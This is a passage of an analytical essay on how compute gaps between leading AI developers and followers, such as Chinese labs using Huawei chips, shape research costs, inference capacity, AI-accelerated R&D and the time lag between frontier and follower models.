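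China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November, is better evidence. The company says it pretrained the model entirely on Huawei's chips. The developers of the 285-billion-parameter model used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and redesigned its architecture to suit them, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). Like Huawei's own team, they used the hardware well by changing the model rather than copying somebody else's design.

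A cluster of this size can train a capable model but is far too small for the largest ones. Each 910C can perform about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% of that rate, 8,192 of them would need about three weeks to match the compute of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, and between eight and nine years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Better communication software could perhaps halve those times, but the larger run would still take at least four years.

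Chinese developers say much the same about their own limits. In December, MiniMax's founder Yan Junjie gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Yan also said that redesigning everything from the architecture to the use of hardware had raised M4's overall efficiency 55-fold in two months. It isn't clear what that figure measures, but even by Yan's account the gain hadn't made up for the shortage of computing power.

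DeepSeek plans to try Huawei's hardware again, using the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its V5 model in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources. V5 would be a more demanding test than Pangu or Xing because DeepSeek needs a model that can compete with the best in the world, and it already knows how Huawei's chips can fail.

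## Compute for experiments

DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei's chips used compute without producing a model, so its cost isn't included in the cost of any model DeepSeek released. Successful developers also do a lot of work that isn't included in these costs. They test changes on small models, then on larger ones to check that the gains hold, since some methods help only at scale. They also generate synthetic data, restart crashed jobs and train whole models they never release.

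### What the final run leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on two figures from press reports. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, and its accounts also included $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and added the result to the $3 billion.

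Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million total for all the final runs.

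Denain and Wu took spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. They matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for training before release. They then converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, using ranges for chip prices and utilization.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
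|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run for one of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute services it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

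The shares also measure money rather than FLOP. Chips are often idle between experiments or while someone fixes a bug, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

If DeepSeek had the same ratios of R&D compute to final-run compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, the $5.9 million for the final runs behind R1 and its base model would imply $26–48 million of R&D compute. This range is only illustrative, but it is probably a better guide to what a new company would need than either $5.9 million or the widely cited $294,000.

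Leaders can afford far more experiments. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, over eleven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent in the periods above. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that he shocked Moonshot's researchers by joking that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s. By comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips slightly inferior to the H100. Lambert's number is probably too high for an average researcher, since half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have supplied only about 280 people with 3,000 chips each. But even 300 chips would let one person test ideas on models of a useful size without waiting for colleagues.

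### The compute behind published ideas

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. The results are also relevant to whether a follower with little compute can find new methods on its own.

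Barnett chose innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of these models. For each one, Barnett read the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained in it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculations, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a large cluster. Researchers tested one method of dividing a model among chips on hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

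Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year across the innovations with a reported figure. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP). Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

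The half of the innovations that would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap are mostly the older ones. Of the eight innovations from 2024 on Barnett's list, seven took at least 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 30 times the cap, and the eighth went slightly over it. The result for eight H100s is even less informative about recent work, because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure and none of those are from 2024.

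But an established follower could have afforded all of them. The most compute-intensive, a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of V3's pretraining compute. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that would cost about $1.6 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with MiniMax's budget.

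These figures are probably well below the compute developers actually use for experiments. Barnett counted only experiments reported in papers on successful ideas, which leaves out failures and early trials. Five of the innovations came from DeepSeek, and their reported experiments add up to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16% of V3's pretraining compute. By comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. DeepSeek may have used less compute for experiments, but the difference suggests that most experiments never reach a paper.

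Barnett also left out post-training and anything closed developers kept secret. The count usually included only the work that introduced an idea, and that idea may have needed much larger tests later. But with less compute, the researchers could have run smaller experiments or stopped bad ones sooner, so the amount they used isn't the minimum they needed.

### What a follower saves

An academic team built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. The team knew that DeepMind's system predicted a protein's structure directly from a set of related protein sequences, and that it used attention and a module designed so that rotating a protein in space doesn't change its predicted shape. DeepMind published the loss functions and training methods only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

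RoseTTAFold's final run took four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100s, or 43,000 chip-hours, which a well-funded university group can afford. Epoch AI converts this to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. The RoseTTAFold figure assumes the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the team made good use of the chip's faster matrix units, RoseTTAFold may have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2.

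RoseTTAFold is good evidence that a rough description can save a follower years of searching, but it doesn't show how many experiments the team needed. AlphaFold 2 was also tiny compared with today's language models, so testing an idea at full size took little compute. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models about two weeks after o1 was announced. If that's true, Anthropic did it with one of the largest research budgets in the industry and may already have been working on something similar.

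Two entries in Barnett's list show how much compute DeepSeek used to test ideas that were already public. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described a way to train a model to fill in a gap in the middle of a text. Their experiments used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third more, to validate the method for itself. DeepSeek's experiments on predicting several tokens at once used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half of what Meta's researchers had used to introduce the idea. DeepSeek changed Meta's method, however, and neither OpenAI's figure nor Meta's includes failed attempts. Still, a follower evidently runs its own tests before putting a public idea into an expensive model.

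The spending figures give another rough estimate of the savings. For each dollar spent on final training runs, MiniMax spent 64% less than OpenAI on other R&D compute, and Z.ai spent 24% less. Excluding its video models, MiniMax also spent about 24% less. If copying explains the whole difference, knowing what works let these companies skip roughly a quarter to two-thirds of their experiments. That saving is useful but far too small to offset a tenfold compute gap.

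This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. OpenAI also pays for basic research that may not lead to a product for years, which would make the followers' savings from copying look too large. But followers may use the compute they save to try new ideas of their own, which would make the savings look too small. Moonshot, for example, could build on DeepSeek's published work and use the compute this saved to test new forms of attention. Experiments would then take up as much of its budget as before, despite the large savings from copying.

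Lambert thinks that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next type of model, and that this explains much of the Chinese developers' efficiency. The evidence supports his view that followers save on finding a research direction. There is weaker evidence that they save on getting a known method to work in a new model, which probably uses much of their experimental compute.

### Choosing better experiments

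A developer can also get more from its compute by choosing better experiments, and AI models have recently become good at this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. At least two experts attempted each task.

In each attempt, the model or expert described an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results, and the model or expert decided what to try next. Each model or expert had 40 hours of chip time. Because Opus 4.8 wrote all the code, differences in the results came mainly from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

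Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert on each task. If the expert reached a score in 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When a model fell short of the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how long the two took to reach the model's final score. They compared the oldest and newest models with reference models closer to their level, then converted the results to the human scale.

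Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were better than the experts' by only about 14% of the gap between a naive solution and the best human one, so its advantage was mostly in reaching a good solution sooner. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

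This skill seems well suited to a follower's work. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no newly invented components. The models mostly tuned known recipes or combined published parts, as the experts did. The models also did much better with a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. A follower often has a clear target because it can compare its model with the leader's on public tests.

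AI models are less good at deciding what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A follower can partly avoid this weakness because the leader's products reveal which problems are worth solving.

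Whether a follower benefits depends on which model it can use. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute for experiments. If both use Opus 5.5, the leader's advantage remains tenfold. If only the leader can use it, and the follower relies on people as good as the recruited experts, the advantage grows to 23-fold. This assumes that the multiplier also applies to large clusters, which Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test. They measured experiments run one after another on a single chip. In that setting, a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time, which isn't the same as having twice as many chips.

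Chinese developers are in the worse position, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had a multiplier of 0.59 and Kimi K3 had 0.45, so both used compute less efficiently than the best experts. Opus 5.5 was about five times as efficient as K3, and at their recent pace the best models improve by that much in about seven months. These scores may overstate how well K3 and GLM 5.3 could replace Claude, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

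Followers that can buy access save a lot of money. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A small American company could therefore get very good experimental work for the price of a few hours of an expert's time. But Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude's output to build competing models, and the leading developers can use their strongest models before selling them.

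## Compute for running models

One attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 in the TasteVal tests, an amount almost any company can afford. But a developer that wants thousands of agents running experiments all day needs a large fleet of chips. So does a follower that has fully reproduced the leader's model or downloaded an equally good one. With fewer chips, it can do any task the leader's model can do, but far fewer at once.

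### Thinking longer and running more copies

A developer can use extra inference compute on a problem by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies in parallel. A model that reasons for longer can check its work, drop a bad approach and try another. But it has to generate its tokens in order, so extra chips do little to shorten the wait.

Long, difficult jobs can already be quite cheap. In an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers had Z.ai's GLM 5.3 study security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users. Without human help, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome. GLM 5.3 is a follower's model with public weights, so anyone with $1,000 and the hardware has access to this ability.

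Kimi K3 gets some of its performance from long reasoning, and users pay for the reasoning every time they run it. The 130 million tokens it used to come third on the Artificial Analysis tests cost about $1,950 at Moonshot's price.

Running parallel copies of a model can help a lot or hardly at all. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points, for 64 times the inference cost. Agents working on separate parts of a software project should do better, but their costs are easier to find than their results. Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for about 100 agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 with a more economical setup. The bill doesn't show how much more 100 agents got done than ten would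 have.

### Ten times the chips

Suppose a follower runs K3 on 10 racks of 72 GB200 chips each, and a leader runs it on 100 such racks. Each rack has about 12.3 terabytes of memory left after loading the model, and an agent with a million tokens of context needs at least 28 gigabytes. A rack can therefore hold at most about 440 such agents, so the follower can hold up to 4,400 and the leader up to 44,000.

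The real numbers would be lower if every agent had to respond quickly, because the agents in a rack share its processing speed. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays recorded work by coding agents to find how many a system can run at once while keeping each above a set speed. Whatever that number is, the leader in this example can run ten times as many agents as the follower.

If the agents do separate jobs, such as answering different customers, ten times the agents get through about ten times the work. The advantage is usually smaller when they all attack the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

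1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 10 agents | 100 agents | Gain from tenfold agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 times |

The leader's extra agents matter most on problems that the model hardly ever solves, but they help there only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the gains are smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent.

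Dividing a project among agents has a different limit, because some steps have to happen one after another. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, and 20 of those hours are steps like this. Ten agents could finish in 28 hours (20 + 80/10), and a hundred agents in 20.8. With ten times as many agents, the leader would finish only about a quarter sooner, even if they lost no time coordinating.

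### Who has the capacity

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips explain much of the difference, because their ability to run agents has improved more than their arithmetic speed. A follower that can only buy older chips would miss some of this improvement. If it expanded its raw capacity 2.6-fold by adding more of the chips it already had, it could run only about 2.6 times as many agents.

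Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had equally good chips and used the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many agents. These shares describe where the chips are, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Smuggling makes the shares less certain too, since Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

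A few American companies are also adding capacity at a pace that followers can't match. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. So a follower can make up for some of its shortage of agents by running a smaller model, if that model is good enough for the job.

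Moonshot released K3, one of the best models in the world, in July 2026. Within days, demand exceeded the compute Moonshot had for running the model, and the company paused new subscriptions so that existing customers could keep using it. Publishing the weights helped users by letting other companies serve K3 on their own chips, but it did not increase Moonshot's own capacity.

Compute shortages may spread. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that demand for tokens is outgrowing the supply of inference, especially for agents with long contexts. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Those users may not lose much, since small models are improving fast enough to match today's best ones soon, but a follower trying to catch up with the leader's research would lose more.

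### AI working on AI research

A leader can sell its inference capacity or use it for its own research. That research may produce a better model, which would then do better research, so a constant gap in compute could produce a growing gap in capability.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research at a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

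METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. It also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Claude Fable 5.2, released a few days after the assessment, scored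 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend predicted, but Epoch AI rightly treats this as a single data point.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

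### What a doubling implies

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be making individual researchers much more than twice as productive, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units a year without faster growth in training compute, methods would have to contribute three. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

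Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, the work has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that it is roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

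A tenfold gain of this kind is much harder to get than ten times as many workers. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring, however many people it added. A follower also couldn't count on matching it by running ten agents per researcher.

Code output is weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. That is a big assumption about machine-written code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

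### What this costs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows roughly how much inference a leader's researchers use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Spending was recently doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

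These figures put the average at $940 a day or more, since the top tenth adds at least $700 to it and the next four-tenths at least $240. At that rate, a follower with 500 researchers would use about $118 million of inference in 250 working days. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year on all its research and development compute. A developer running its own model would pay less than the retail price, and K3 is cheaper than OpenAI's best models. But a company of MiniMax's size would still have to give up a large share of its experiments to give its staff as much inference as OpenAI does.

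### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR itself had limited access, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

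Agents still depend on people. OpenAI found that a human had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a minimal share of its researchers' agent use. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but its compute had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

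The most important doubt concerns compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this model of progress in methods:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55), while ten times both gives ten times. Tadepalli argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. This is an inference from Anthropic's incentives, so it's weaker evidence than a direct record of its experiments would be.

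OpenAI also says that compute limits its progress and may become a bigger limit as agents remove other limits. When new security rules in August cut the compute going to RL on its Astra models by 59% in a week, the company's other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

If Tadepalli is right, AI agents account for less of Anthropic's acceleration, but a follower isn't much better off. It would need chips to run agents and more chips for experiments, and any chip it used for one would be unavailable for the other, while the leader can add chips for both.

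An example shows how the gap might grow. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's training compute, and that without AI assistance each developer's methods would become three times as efficient every year. With AI, the leader doubles its pace, so its methods become nine times as efficient in a year (3²). The follower has fewer agents and increases its pace by only 50%, so its methods become 5.2 times as efficient (3^1.5). The leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10-fold to 17-fold after one year and 30-fold after two, though neither developer's share of the chips has changed.

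The two rates are invented, and METR has measured the acceleration at only one company. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the leader's new methods reached the follower and worked equally well there, the advantage would shrink back to tenfold.

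## How a compute gap limits the spread of ideas

A follower that learns all of the leader's methods still has fewer chips to use them on, so its models stay behind. How long they stay behind depends on the size of the compute gap and how quickly the follower's effective compute grows.

### From a compute gap to a delay

Suppose the leader has G times the follower's effective compute, and the follower's grows g-fold a year. After T years the follower has g^T times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^T = G. Taking logarithms gives:

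T = ln G / ln g

The inputs below are illustrative.

| What the follower has | G | g | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods, which triple its effective compute each year | 10 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| The same, plus 2.5 times as much chip capacity each year | 10 | 7.5 | 1.1 years |
| The same, plus a one-time fourfold gain from distillation | 2.5 | 7.5 | about 5 months |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to make up as a tenfold one. At g = 7.5, the hundredfold gap takes 2.3 years.

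T is the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now, and by then the leader will have moved on. If both grow at the same rate, the follower stays T behind indefinitely. If the leader grows 15-fold a year and the follower 7.5-fold, a tenfold gap puts the follower where the leader was 10 months ago, but it will need 14 months to get to where the leader is today. Published lags are usually the backward-looking kind, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

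The formula leaves out a lot. It assumes the follower gets each of the leader's methods immediately and can make them work. Even then, as Epoch AI points out, the follower would have to start a new training run, which might take three months. The formula also treats all effective compute as interchangeable, so it can't represent private data, unsuitable hardware or methods that save more compute in larger runs. The gain from distillation lasts only while the follower has a stronger teacher. A company that downloads another developer's weights avoids the delay altogether.

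### Measured lags

Researchers have measured shorter lags than most of those in the table. On 3 December 2026, the best model with public weights was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score on a general index of benchmarks Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months on 16 October. That figure was for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and K3.1 Pro came out soon afterwards, so the cybersecurity lag may have narrowed since. At g = 7.5, a three-month lag implies only a 1.7-fold gap in effective compute, and a lag of six and a half months implies about a threefold gap. If the leaders' true advantage is closer to tenfold, either followers get more from their compute than the leaders do, or the tests miss part of the lead.

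### Why practical use may lag further

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Epoch index accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, and K3 did badly on one of the hardest, FrontierMath, where it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

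People don't always prefer the model with the higher benchmark scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 could outscore Fable 5 on benchmarks they selected, yet they and others at SemiAnalysis still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model. They also note that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on RL environments that closely resemble it.

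Long jobs can turn a small difference in reliability into a large one. Suppose the leader's model gets 99.9% of steps right and the follower's gets 99%. A test of single steps would show them less than one point apart. On a job with 100 steps, all of which must go right, the leader's model would succeed 90% of the time and the follower's 37%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a formula for the longest job that a model completes with probability q when its error rate per step is ε:

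number of steps ≈ −ln(q) / ε

By that calculation, the follower's model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and the leader's model has the same chance of completing one with 693 steps. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

There is some sign of this in hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reports that on narrow tasks GLM 5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

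Lags also look shorter when researchers compare only models that the public can use. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with public weights, reached the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 177 days before Raschka's comparison. But Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01 rates that model slightly above Fable 5. If the staff had the version Anthropic later announced, which isn't certain, Ergo was about nine months behind Anthropic's in-house model.

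### The access effect and the performance effect

A capability can spread widely without the leader losing its advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this by separating two effects of falling costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people could therefore afford a classifier that good, which the paper calls the access effect. But anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could train a better one than before, which it calls the performance effect.

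They illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, who acquire the same capability one after another. The lag formula can roughly estimate the delays in such a sequence. Suppose the leader has just reached a capability, a rival company has a tenth of its effective compute, a university group has a thousandth, and all three grow 7.5-fold a year. The company reaches the capability after 1.1 years and the university after 3.4. By then the leader has a thousand times the effective compute that the capability required, so the university has gained something useful but is as far behind as it was at the start.

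The leader's advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly improves them. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small edge can be worth a lot. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead if switching to a rival is inconvenient.

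Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone's investment stays constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements. They then relaxed both assumptions, and each change favoured the leader. The biggest investors have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Some also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost their customers. The release of model weights is the main factor that reduces the leader's advantage.

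In their summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its wider spread the "critical period". In that time, governments and companies can prepare, for instance by using the leader's model to find software flaws before attackers have a similar model. If the lag in cybersecurity is still about six months, they have roughly that long to prepare. They would have less time if the leader published the model's weights or someone stole them.

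### Can a follower make up a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI considers whether a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference by inventing better methods, replicating the leader's methods, or distilling the leader's models. Each closes the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI concludes that all three together probably aren't enough, though it doesn't rule out a surprise on the scale of reasoning models.

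Scarce compute gives followers a reason to look for efficient methods, and a risky idea costs less to try in a small training run than in a huge one. But leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those companies also had more researchers and an earlier start, and the experiments for the original Transformer took only eight chips, so this history is weaker evidence for the advantage of compute than it seems. Still, it doesn't suggest that followers will regularly out-invent leaders.

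Replication helps followers, but leaders also read followers' papers, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic study that found that a 10% increase in research spending by other companies working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable, and the study adds little to the argument because market value is a very poor measure of how much compute a known algorithm saves.

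Distillation is the most lopsided of the three, and by Epoch AI's rough guess it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will overtake it, but much less reason to expect the follower to be far behind. A fourfold gain reduces the tenfold gap to 2.5-fold, which takes only about five months to make up at the growth rates assumed above. Epoch AI's own index shows much the same pattern, with followers never in the lead but never very far behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. From January to May 2026, the best models with public weights trailed closed ones by an average of four months.

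AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* likewise predicts that China will be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute. A fivefold gap would take nearly ten months to close at g = 7.5. For a delay of three to six months, distillation or something else would have to reduce the gap to between 1.7- and 2.7-fold, which is plausible if Epoch AI's guess is about right. National totals are also a poor guide to the gap between two developers, because both countries divide their chips among many companies.

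RAND went further in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), expecting Chinese models to match American ones that year, but they didn't on Epoch AI's index. RAND's main point, however, was that a country can have a model as good as its rival's best and still have far less compute to run it. K3's release soon provided an example.

### The case that compute is a weaker barrier

About a week before Moonshot announced K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. The Decoder reported in *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* that K3 came close enough to the best American models to make some people doubt this. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that export controls and enormous investments in data centres rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She thinks a small team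 with good judgement can greatly reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model, even if the team lacks the resources to serve the model to customers.

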